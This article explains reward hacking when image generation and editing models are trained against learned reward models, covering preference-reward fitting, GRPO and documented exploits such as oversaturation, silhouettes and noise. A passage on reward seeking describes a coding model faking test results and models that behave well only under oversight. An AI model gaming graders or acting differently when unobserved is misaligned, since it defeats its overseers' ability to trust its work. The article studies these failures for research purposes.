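# Reward Hacking in Learned Reward Models for Image Editing

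## How image models are trained against a learned score

Reward hacking in image editing is a training failure in which an image model's score rises but its pictures do not improve. Developers now commonly finish training an image model by having it produce pictures, scoring them with a second network called the reward model, and adjusting the image model to raise the scores. The reward model predicts how people would judge a picture. Some of its predictions are wrong, and training tends to push the image model toward pictures that the reward model overrates.

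A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written prompt alone, while an editing model takes a source image and an instruction and returns an edited image. Reward training first became standard for text-to-image models, and editing models later adopted much of the method.

Suppose someone has a photograph of a blue car parked outside a brick house and types "make the car red". A good edit repaints the car and leaves the house, the street and the number plate alone. An untouched copy still shows a blue car. An over-edited picture shows a red car, but the paint glows, the sky has turned to sunset and the house has new windows. A person can easily rank the three. Problems arise when a network has to rank such results a few hundred thousand times while another network changes in response to its scores.

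### From noise to picture

Most current image models build a picture out of random noise. To train one, developers blend a real picture $x_0$ with a frame of pure noise $x_1$ to get $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, where $t$ runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the text, and learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the picture to the noise. Researchers call this direction the velocity and the training method flow matching. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from fresh noise, computes the velocity, takes a small step against it and repeats. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available text-to-image model, takes 40 steps by default.

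Diffusion models, the older family, also learn to reverse a gradual noising process. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) treats flow matching as one way to formulate the same process. The paper describes the network's prediction at each step as pointing toward an average of all the clean images that the noisy image could still become. Early on, that average covers a great many images, so the broad layout settles first and the detail last.

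An editing model works the same way with more input. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) describes an editor that learns the ordinary velocity target from one long sequence that joins the encoded source image and the instruction. In the *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026), the source image enters clean while the target starts out noisy, and patches at the same place in both carry the same spatial coordinates. This helps the network keep the brick house where it was, but presumably also makes it easy to copy the whole photograph.

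FireRed's developers first pre-trained their editor on a very large, noisy collection of images, then fine-tuned it on examples of instructions and finished edits, and finally trained it with reinforcement learning. In the first two stages, the model learns by imitation, and every training image is an example of what the output should look like. In reinforcement learning, the model has no correct output to imitate and learns from a score instead.

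### Fitting a score to human choices

The score usually comes from a preference reward, a reward model that developers fit to human choices between pairs of images. For *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected about 10,000 such choices. Annotators saw a source image, an instruction and two edits, and picked the better edit or marked the two as the same. For *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used over 200,000 pairs, which they derived from annotators' ratings of each edit. Annotators gave 1 to 4 points for how well the edit followed the instruction and for visual quality. The reward model is a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, with a small extra part that turns its internal representation of the source image, instruction and edited image into a number.

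To get from choices to numbers, researchers generally start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If image A has score $r_A$ and image B has score $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the good red-car edit a score of 2.0 and the untouched copy 1.0. Since $e^{2}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{1}$ about 2.72, the formula predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose the good edit. The penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that choice. This is 0.31 if the annotator chose the good edit and 1.31 if the annotator chose the copy. Fitting adjusts the network's weights to minimize the total penalty over all pairs. If 90 annotators in 100 had chosen the good edit, the best-fitting gap between the two scores would be about 2.2 rather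 than 1.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as any other pair with that difference, so a high score has no meaning on its own.

The formula also has no term for why a person chose as they did. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the two images in a typical pair differ in style, defects and content all at once, so a reward model can predict most choices correctly from appearance. To test how much else four widely used reward models had learned, they compared each model's scores for a correct and an incorrect caption of the same image. On Winoground, a benchmark whose paired captions describe the same things in different arrangements, the four models scored the correct caption higher 54 to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

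The human choices are noisy too. Wu and colleagues measured agreement among their trained annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and got 0.67 for instruction following and 0.60 for visual quality. So a reward model for edits learns an imperfect summary of judgements that people partly disagree on, and they disagree more about visual quality than about whether the edit followed the instruction.

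Some teams prompt a general vision-language model to act as a judge instead of fitting a reward model. For instance, they ask it whether a picture is a good image of the prompt and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes using a language model as a judge as common practice in reinforcement learning for image editing.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the image model being trained is called the policy, and the same model before reward training is called the base model. The dominant method is now Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers adapted from language models in 2025. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 on using it to generate images, video, speech and other outputs.

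A round of training begins with the policy sampling a group of different edits for one source image and one instruction. Flow models need a modification to do this, because their sampler is deterministic and the same starting noise always produces the same picture. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a little fresh noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of pictures unchanged. It also cuts the number of steps from 40 to 10 during training, which makes training more than four times faster, and returns to 40 for final use.

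Next, the reward model scores each finished image. The partly denoised images before it get no score, so a single score covers every step from noise to the final image.

Then comes the comparison. What counts is each picture's advantage, meaning how far its score lies above or below the rest of its group. With invented scores for the red car, in which the average is 1.5:

| Edit in the group | Score | Against the average | Effect of training |
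|---|---|---|---|
| Over-edited picture | 2.6 | +1.1 | much more likely |
| Good edit | 2.0 | +0.5 | more likely |
| Untouched copy | 1.0 | −0.5 | less likely |
| Car half painted | 0.4 | −1.1 | much less likely |

To make a picture more likely, the algorithm shifts the network's velocity toward the random nudges the sampler took while generating it. If a picture scores below average, the algorithm shifts the velocity away from them. A cap limits how far any one update can move the model. The updated policy then samples a new group, and the process repeats.

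In the table, the good edit gains, as it should, but the over-edited picture gains more. The untouched copy loses only because its score is below the group average. If the policy were weak at repainting cars and the other three attempts were smeared images with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the average would drop to 0.5. The copy, at 1.0, would then have the highest score in the group, and training would reinforce leaving the image unchanged.

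Liu and colleagues used this loop to raise Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval from 63% to 95%. GenEval uses an object detector and fixed rules to check whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and place. Gains for editing models can be much smaller. *JoyAI-Image* reports that its reinforcement-learning stage raised the model's score on ImgEdit-Bench, an editing benchmark, from 4.40 to 4.46.

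Algorithms vary in how they turn scores into updates. In *Trust Your Critic*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained their editor with DiffusionNFT, which contrasts high-scoring and low-scoring samples within the ordinary flow-matching objective. McAllister and colleagues generate pictures in pairs and move the model from the lower-scoring one toward the higher-scoring one. Their runs lasted up to 1,000 rounds of 432 pairs, or 864,000 scored pictures. In a run of that size, a reward model flaw that affects one picture in a thousand would produce hundreds of flawed scores, each of which would feed into an update.

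### Sending the gradient straight through

A more direct method trains the image model with the negative of the score as an ordinary loss. This is possible because the reward model is a neural network, so calculus can give the rate at which its score changes with each pixel, and the chain rule can carry this gradient back to the image model's weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) showed that the gradient can pass back through the whole sampling process, and proposed versions that need less computation because they send it through only the last few steps. An older method, ReFL, sends the gradient through a single step near the end.

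Direct backpropagation is attractive because it is fast. The gradient gives the direction of improvement from a single sample, whereas the group method has to produce a better picture by chance before it can reinforce it. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) rates direct backpropagation as much faster than PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm from which GRPO descends. However, the reward must be differentiable, which rules out physical simulations and human verdicts. The reward model that Guo and colleagues built also poses a problem, because it writes out its reasoning word by word before it gives a score, and gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of words.

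Guo and colleagues also call ReFL prone to severe reward hacking. One explanation is that direct access to the gradient makes hacking easier. In the car example, the gradient may indicate that slightly more saturated pixels along the bonnet would raise the score, even if no sampled picture has ever looked like that, and the next update pushes the model in that direction. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports this explanation as another team's hypothesis. It may well be right, but the paper's own experiments used reinforcement learning and still produced hacking under every reward examined, so giving up the gradient does not eliminate hacking.

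### The proxy and the aim

All these methods maximise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can write down as a formula. McAllister and colleagues call this the true reward. In the red-car case, it is roughly what the person who typed the instruction would think of the result. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score without improving the true reward, or while making it worse.

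In this invented example, the reward model assigned 2.6 to the over-edited picture and 2.0 to the good edit. By the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores predict that about 65 in 100 people would prefer the picture with the sunset and the new windows. Among people who wanted a red car, perhaps 10 in 100 would. This scoring error becomes reward hacking when training acts on it and the policy starts adding sunsets to pictures regardless of the request.

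When Zhao and colleagues rewarded their editor equally for carrying out the instruction and for preserving the rest of the image, it gradually began returning pictures nearly identical to the input, because preserving the image was easier than carrying out the instruction.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy reward as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that, across all possible policies that involve some randomness, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant and therefore useless. A real training run can reach only some of these policies from its base model, so the theorem does not show that every run will go wrong, but it does rule out a useful reward model that is safe to maximise without limit. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as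 occurring when the trained policy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. Image researchers often use the word more loosely, and Hong and colleagues include cases in which the score rises but the pictures do not improve.

McAllister and colleagues explain that the imitation objective used in pre-training compares the whole output with real pictures, while a reward constrains only what it measures and lets everything else drift. If the reward model is insensitive to the windows of the house, nothing in reward training prevents the image model from changing them.

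Reward hacking is older than image generators. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing program that circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets and outscored human players by 20% without finishing the race. In December 2026, the AI safety researcher Alex Meinke used the same boat in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* to distinguish reward hacking, where a model does something its designers did not intend and scores well for it, from reward seeking, where a model reasons about what would score well and acts on the answer. A coding model that considers faking its test results, but holds back because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. If it concludes that faking would score well and goes ahead, it is doing both. The boat program hacked its reward but did not seek it, because it had no concept of a reward.

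Image models of the kind described above are like the boat in this respect. The network maps a noisy frame, a source image and an instruction to a velocity, and the reward model's score affects it only by changing its weights. Some samples happen to score well, and training makes similar samples more common. Papers often describe this selection as the model having "discovered" a trick. Meinke warns that a competent reward seeker behaves well under oversight and may stop doing so once it predicts that the graders are absent or easy to fool. By contrast, an editor that has drifted into adding sunsets will add them whether or not anyone is checking, so people who look at enough of its pictures can notice the problem.

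## How text-to-image models exploit their reward models

The flaws an image model develops in reward training depend largely on which reward model scores its images. Some reward models give higher scores to vivid colour. Others base their scores almost entirely on whether the right objects are present. Researchers documented most of these weaknesses in text-to-image models.

### What each kind of reward model responds to

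Many preference rewards start from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers and a text into another, and the two lists are similar when the text describes the picture. The simplest reward model of this kind, Aesthetic Score, ignores the prompt. According to *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it scores a picture by applying a linear formula, fitted by its developers to 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10, to CLIP's numbers for the picture. The highest-rated pictures were mostly artworks, so a photograph of a dog would presumably tend to score lower than a painting of one.

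Human Preference Score (HPS) and PickScore also take the prompt into account. Their developers fine-tuned CLIP on human choices between images. Visitors to a public website made about 500,000 of these choices for PickScore (*Arena-T2I Hard*, 2026). ImageReward uses BLIP, a related network that can connect individual words to parts of the picture. Its developers trained it on about 137,000 rankings by expert annotators, who assessed how well each image matched the prompt, how few faults it had and whether it was harmless. *Arena-T2I Hard* concludes that ImageReward's score depends more on the prompt than PickScore's does.

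*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) points out that HPS and PickScore may rank the same images differently because they were trained on different preference data. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) compared them in inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of a picture. PickScore gave higher scores to dim lighting, muted colours and simple compositions with few details, while HPS tended to favour the opposite. PickScore worked well with an inpainting model whose pictures were already vibrant, and HPS worked well with one whose pictures were plain. A biased reward model can therefore correct a fault in the base model at first, but the score gives no signal to stop training once the colours look right.

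Biases like these can also override the prompt. *Position* (2025), a paper on how reward models narrow artistic expression, tested reward models on prompts that ask for an unconventional look. Each model had to choose between a conventional image and one that matched the prompt. PickScore chose the matching image 85% of the time, ImageReward 76%, and HPS only 57%. HPS tends to mark down murky, badly lit photographs, even when a user asks for one.

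Object detectors make up a second family. Grounding DINO, the most common in this research, takes a phrase such as "a red bench" and draws boxes around matching objects. A reward based on it checks the presence, number and position of objects, much as GenEval does. It measures little about beauty and can accept malformed objects, such as a bench with five legs.

The third family consists of vision-language models that act as judges. ORM (outcome reward model) assesses whether an image matches its prompt and takes its score from the probability of a particular answer word. VQAScore works similarly. UnifiedReward analyses the image and then writes out a score, and DeQA rates image quality. Newer preference rewards such as HPSv3 also start from a vision-language model instead of CLIP, so the distinction between them and judges is less clear.

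### Telling clean images from defective ones

A useful reward model should give a lower score to an image with a mangled object. Hong and colleagues tested this on 202 pairs of generated images. The images in each pair had the same prompt, but human annotators had judged one clean and the other defective. They gave a reward model one point if it scored the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing if it scored the defective image higher. Random guessing would score 50%.

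| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

Random guessing would favor the clean image in 87 to 115 of the 202 pairs about 95% of the time. HPS and DeQA fall inside that range, so the test gives no evidence that their scores respond to defects. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, a network that rates image quality without using the prompt, fall below it, meaning they tended to score the defective image higher.

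Grounding DINO and ORM have accuracy similar to that of HPS, but for a different reason. Both gave the two images identical scores in more than 70% of pairs. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher 78% of the time with Grounding DINO and 74% with ORM. Differences in their scores therefore carry some information about defects, but the scores seldom differ. HPS always gives the two images different scores, but the difference is nearly useless for telling which image is clean.

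For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS scored the clean image 0.227 and the defective one 0.290. Grounding DINO scored both 0.9, since both contained a detectable handbag and toaster. ORM scored the clean image 0.60 and the defective one a perfect 1.0. If these two images had been in the same group during training, HPS and ORM would each have rewarded the defective image more, and Grounding DINO would have rewarded both equally.

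When two images get the same score, training reinforces or discourages both equally, even if one has a mangled handle. Training with HPS would be about as likely to reinforce a defect alone as to discourage it. But if a defect tends to appear in busy, colourful pictures, and HPS gives those pictures higher scores, training will make the defect more common along with the colour.

ImageReward did best among the existing models, perhaps because its annotators assessed faults in the image as well as its match with the prompt. It still preferred the defective image in 62 pairs. The test used a fixed set of images, whereas training favours images that the reward model overrates, so error rates could well be higher during training.

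### Training on one reward at a time

To see what these weaknesses lead to, Hong and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro separately on HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM, and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. They tracked scores from eight reward models during training. Janus-Pro is an openly available model that generates an image as a sequence of discrete codes, somewhat as a language model generates words, instead of by removing noise. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, though the graphs for HPS stop at 1,200 because the scores collapsed soon afterwards.

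| Reward in training | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Grounding DINO, ORM | Vibrant backgrounds, oversaturated colour |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both, more moderately | No clear collapse | Still saturated and unrealistic |

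Scores from reward models in the same family as the training reward rose, while scores from other families fell. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent upward trend in any run. If the pictures had improved overall, all eight scores should have tended to rise together. Most of the gain must therefore have come from features that raise scores in only one family of reward models.

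The generated images fit this explanation. Training on HPS made colours more striking but made objects and their arrangement worse. Training on the detector or ORM produced plain scenes with easily recognisable objects, and the images were less varied and less realistic. A plain background probably helps a detector find objects, so training removes surrounding detail, such as the park around a bench.

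Every run also produced the same kinds of structural defect. Tennis rackets were bent in impossible ways, people had duplicated limbs, and one picture merged a human body with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the detector did not remove these defects, which is consistent with the results on the 202 pairs. Hong and colleagues built a reward model, ArtifactReward, to detect them, and its scores did not rise meaningfully in any of the four runs.

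When Hong and colleagues repeated the runs with the seven-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, the scores moved in much the same way, and again no reward reduced the defects. This suggests that the defects were not simply due to the small model's size.

It is harder to tell whether the trained models were worse overall. Hong and colleagues also ran them on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some world knowledge. The prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", for example, should produce a picture of mooncakes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated each picture on its match with the prompt, its realism and its aesthetic quality.

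| Reward in training | Match, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Match, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The small model improved on all three measures under every reward, including realism under HPS, which suggests that reward training can help as well as harm. The base model was weak, and training apparently fixed some of its faults, though it also added saturated colours and didn't correct the bent rackets. The larger model had less to gain. Under HPS, its realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and its match with the prompt slipped, while its aesthetic rating rose by a fifth, but ORM improved it on all three measures.

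GPT-4o's aesthetic ratings are open to doubt. Hong and colleagues found that the ratings often dropped when ArtifactReward made the pictures less saturated, and treated the drop as an expected side effect of toning down exaggerated colour. So GPT-4o probably shares some of HPS's bias, and part of the aesthetic gain in the table may come from the exploit itself.

### Oversaturated, dark and blacked-out pictures

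HPS has a similar effect on flow models. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an openly available text-to-image model, with the Flow-GRPO method, using the second version of HPS as the reward. The score rose throughout training, but at around step 160 the images started to become severely oversaturated.

Besides damaging colour, training on HPS made the model worse at following some instructions. Wang and colleagues tested it on UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checks specific requirements one by one. The overall score fell from 61.3 to 58.8, and the score for following a requested style fell from 83.9 to 75.2. On GenEval, the share of prompts for which the model produced the correct number of objects fell from 72% to 63%. On T2I-CompBench, the score for giving objects the right colours rose slightly, but the score for placing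 them correctly fell from 28 to 22.

Other reward models did not detect this. Scores from PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score, which were not used in training, all rose slightly, so a developer who used them as an independent check would have concluded that the training had worked. These models draw on similar human choice data to HPS and presumably reward some of the same surface features.

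Training on UnifiedReward had the opposite effect, with images drifting toward an unnaturally dark style as the score rose steadily. This time, though, the model also got better at following prompts, with its UniGenBench score rising from 61.3 to 63.6 and its GenEval score from 62.9 to 67.3. PickScore also rose, from 22.4 to 22.9, but this is only weak evidence that the dark images looked good, because PickScore gave higher scores to dim lighting in the inpainting experiments. Wang and colleagues attribute both the saturation and the darkening partly to the way GRPO magnifies small differences between scores, so the reward models' biases may not be the whole cause.

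The UnifiedReward example shows why it helps to separate what a picture depicts from how it looks. A model can get better at one and worse at the other during the same run, and an average over benchmarks would hide the decline. In this case the benchmarks mostly tested content, and the fault was in the lighting.

Zhao and colleagues found a more extreme exploit when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with instruction following as the only reward. The model behaved normally on long, detailed prompts, but on short prompts that only named an object, it tended to produce a bare black silhouette. A silhouette of a cow satisfies the prompt "a cow", in a sense. It would not satisfy a longer prompt that mentioned brown patches or wet grass, which probably explains why the model failed only on short prompts.

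Zhao and colleagues responded by multiplying the instruction-following score by a term that depends on image quality:

$$R = \text{InstructionFollowing} \times (0.4 + 0.6 \times \text{Quality})$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A silhouette with an instruction score of 1 and a quality score of 0 receives a reward of 0.4, compared with 1.0 for a well-made picture of a cow. A beautiful picture of the wrong animal, with an instruction score of 0, receives no reward. If the formula were a plain average of the two scores, both failures would receive 0.5, and a model could earn half the reward while ignoring the prompt. With the product, a picture must follow the instruction to earn any reward, and Zhao and colleagues report that this effectively curbed the silhouettes. A policy can still exploit the quality score, however, if that score fails to detect some flaws.

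### Written text and pure noise

Exploits of this kind go back to the first experiments with reinforcement learning on diffusion models. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* introduced the DDPO algorithm and applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For one of the rewards, LLaVA, an early vision-language model, wrote a short description of each generated picture, and a second program measured how closely the description matched the prompt.

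The reward failed on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The image model began to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA's description matched the writing rather than the turtles, so the picture scored well. Security researchers already knew of such typographic attacks, in which writing placed in an image changes how a network classifies it. Nobody designed this one. Training presumably reinforced letter-like shapes that had appeared by chance in early samples.

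Another DDPO experiment used prompts describing animals in unlikely situations, such as a dolphin riding a bike. During training, the pictures matched their prompts much better, but nearly all of them also became cartoonish, though the reward was not designed to favour cartoons. The paper offers two explanations. The base model may have learned from data in which cycling animals are usually drawings, or LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily than photographs. Only the second would be a weakness in the reward, and the experiment could not show which was correct. A shift in style therefore does not prove reward hacking, even when the score also rises.

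A third reward gave higher scores to pictures that produced larger files after JPEG compression. The model first added sharp edges and fine-grained noise, and eventually produced nothing but noise. The reward measured file size exactly, and noise does compress badly, but nothing in the reward required the result to still be a picture of an animal. The project page for *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* reports that, with long enough training on any of the objectives, the model destroyed any meaningful content to raise its score.

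At the time, the researchers dealt with the problem by manually picking the last saved version of each model before the pictures deteriorated. This works if someone can recognise the deterioration, which is easy with noise and harder with a gradual loss of realism.

### Training on millions of human votes

One response is to train a better preference reward on more human judgements. *HPSv3* (2025) did this with about a million human choices and a vision-language model in place of CLIP. It applied the same reinforcement-learning procedure to ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3, and reports that HPSv3 reduced reward hacking, though it does not claim to have eliminated it. The evidence is a comparison of sample pictures by HPSv3's own developers.

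*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference reward trained on human votes at Arena, the company where the researchers work. Arena runs a public leaderboard where people see two images for the same prompt and vote for the better one without knowing which models made them. After removing careless votes and poor prompts, the researchers had around 5 million votes on the output of more than 100 text-to-image models. The reward starts from a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers also slightly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images to make the scores less sensitive to such properties.

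They then trained FLUX.2-dev, a newer relative of FLUX.1-dev, on this reward alone and compared its pictures with the base model's on 1,000 real user prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged each pair twice, with the order of the pictures swapped. A win rate of 0.5 would mean the two models were equally good.

| Base model | Preference reward | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
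| FLUX.2-dev | Arena | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Ideogram-4 | Arena | 0.266 | 0.285 |
| Ideogram-4 | PickScore | 0.334 | 0.403 |

FLUX.2 trained with a reward based on 5 million votes had a win rate of 0.507 (95% confidence interval 0.480 to 0.533), which gives no evidence of an overall improvement. Even this win rate is somewhat inflated, because Ban and colleagues evaluated five checkpoints from each run on these prompts and reported the best one. When GPT-5.4 judged the same images, it preferred the base model.

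Which preference reward looks better for FLUX.2 also depends on the judge. The model trained on Arena's reward has the higher win rate under Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the one trained on PickScore has the higher win rate under GPT-5.4. It would be risky to conclude from this that either reward is better. Neither judge's win rates show a clear gain from training on either reward alone.

Ideogram-4 did much worse. It was the strongest open model on Arena's leaderboard, but after training on the Arena reward it lost to its own base version in about 73 of 100 comparisons. This happened even though Ban and colleagues had added a second reward for rendering text correctly, because they had found that reward training could badly damage this ability. Like the larger Janus-Pro, Ideogram-4 started from a higher level, so a preference reward had less to improve and could do more damage. Developers improving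 an already strong model should probably expect this problem, although two examples are not enough to establish a rule and the models differ in many other ways.

Gemini 3.5 Flash also judged which picture followed the prompt more closely at checkpoints from the FLUX.2 runs. Both trained models fell below 0.5 against the base model on this question and kept getting worse, even though the model trained on Arena's reward matched or beat the base model on aesthetic quality. The PickScore run was already behind overall at the first checkpoint, after about 35,000 scored pictures. In sample images, the models trained on preference alone added generic decoration and left out requested details.

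Ban and colleagues attribute this to the way a preference reward compresses everything into one number. Suppose leaving out a requested object lowers a picture's score by 0.3 points, while more dramatic lighting raises it by 0.5. The net score rises by 0.2, so training reinforces both changes. If lighting is easier to improve than the accuracy of the scene, the policy will make many such trades. More votes would make the two estimates more precise but wouldn't prevent the trade.

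The votes may also understate how serious an omission is. A missing object matters only for prompts that mention it, and someone comparing two attractive pictures can easily overlook it. According to Ban and colleagues, the preference signal largely fails to capture such requirements, which appear only sparsely in the votes.

The FLUX.2 model trained on Arena's reward alone did slightly better on 791 prompts from a public benchmark, with a win rate of 0.527. Ban and colleagues think these prompts are less demanding than those of real users. This would fit their explanation, since a model has less to leave out when a prompt is short and has few requirements.

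More human votes did help once other rewards covered some of the preference reward's blind spots. Ban and colleagues also trained FLUX.2 on a combined reward, which adds separate checks that the picture contains what the prompt asked for and has no unwanted additions. The win rate was 0.537 when the preference reward was trained on 10,000 votes, 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000 and 0.642 with the full collection. Even so, the preference reward trained on 10,000 votes did better with these checks than the one trained on 5 million votes did without them.

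## Why an edit is harder to score than a single image

A text-to-image reward model needs at most a prompt and a picture. To score an edit, a reward model also needs the source image, because the same output can be a good edit of one photograph and a bad edit of another. If the instruction is to make a blue car red, a picture of a red car outside a brick house is the right result when the source showed the car outside that house, but not when it showed the car on a beach, because the editor has also replaced the background.

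### Three inputs and three dimensions

Researchers commonly assess an edit on three dimensions, which Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?*, write as functions of different inputs:

$$r_{\text{exec}}(I_{\text{ref}}, q, I_{\text{edit}}) \qquad r_{\text{cons}}(I_{\text{ref}}, q, I_{\text{edit}}) \qquad r_{\text{qual}}(I_{\text{edit}})$$

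Here $I_{\text{ref}}$ is the source image, $q$ is the instruction, and $I_{\text{edit}}$ is the edited image. Execution is how fully the edited image follows the instruction. Consistency is how well it preserves everything the instruction did not mention. Visual quality is how natural and free of defects it looks, which a judge can assess from the edited image alone.

Each dimension detects a failure that the other two miss. An untouched copy of the photograph has perfect consistency and looks as good as the source, so it loses marks only for execution. A picture of a different red car on a different street loses marks only for consistency. A flat red patch pasted over the bodywork carries out the instruction and leaves the street unchanged, so it loses marks only for visual quality. A reward model that leaves out one dimension will give close to full marks to the failure that dimension detects.

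Consistency is hard to score because what should stay the same depends on the instruction. Repainting a car should also change its reflection in a wet street, and "make it winter" should change nearly every pixel. Visual quality is less of a problem, but a score that ignores the source image can mark down a faithful edit of a grainy photograph and favour an editor that removes the grain without being asked.

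*ReasonEdit* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a metric performs when it lacks one of the inputs. The paper compares automatic scores with human ratings of about 18,000 edits from 17 models. The table gives the rank correlations between them, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Metric | Inputs it uses | Execution | Consistency | Visual quality |
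|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Source and edited image | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| BRISQUE | Edited image | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| PickScore | Text and edited image | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| ImageReward | Text and edited image | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| ReasonEdit | All three | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

LPIPS measures how much two images differ in the features a neural network extracts from them. It tracks consistency fairly well, but it doesn't take the instruction as input, so it can't distinguish a requested change from an accidental one. PickScore can take the instruction into account but barely measures consistency.

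ImageReward's 0.40 on consistency is surprising for a model that never receives the source image. The weaker editors in the collection probably tended to fail on every measure at once, so a metric that penalizes ugly images also penalizes many that changed too much. This overlap would help less in reward training, where every edit in a group comes from the same editor.

ReasonEdit's own figures overstate its performance because it learned from ratings in the same collection. On IEQA, a collection it had not trained on, its correlation averaged 0.58 over the three dimensions, which was still the best result among the judges tested.

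### The same dimensions under other names

Papers label the three dimensions in confusing ways, and much of the confusion comes from VIEScore, a widely used method of prompting a general vision-language model to score images. VIEScore reports "semantic consistency" and "perceptual quality", but its semantic consistency score covers both execution and consistency. *SpatialReward* (Long, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits that score into two marks from 0 to 25, one for the success of the edit and one for over-editing, where 25 means a minimal but effective change. It also splits perceptual quality into naturalness and freedom from artifacts.

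VIEScore takes the lower mark from each pair, multiplies the two and takes the square root. If the over-edited red car gets 24 for success, 6 for over-editing and 20 for each quality mark, its overall score is $\sqrt{6 \times 20} \approx 11$. An untouched copy gets 0 for success, so its overall score is 0 however well it preserves the street. Other papers take a weighted average of the marks for success and over-editing. With an average, a rise in "semantic consistency" can mean that an editor carries out more instructions but preserves less of the source.

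Two other works divide the dimensions further. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), a pair of benchmarks for editors and their reward models, counts the use of world knowledge as part of execution. *CheckDistill* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to the edited object from changes to its surroundings. The edit loses marks for "attribute preservation" if the red car also gets new wheels, and for "context preservation" if the house gets new windows.

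| Source | Execution | Consistency | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Edit execution | Reference consistency | Pure image quality |
| Chen and colleagues | Instruction alignment | Content preservation | Visual quality |
| *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* | Instruction awareness | Visual consistency | Visual quality |
| Long and colleagues | Instruction following | Source consistency | Perceptual quality |
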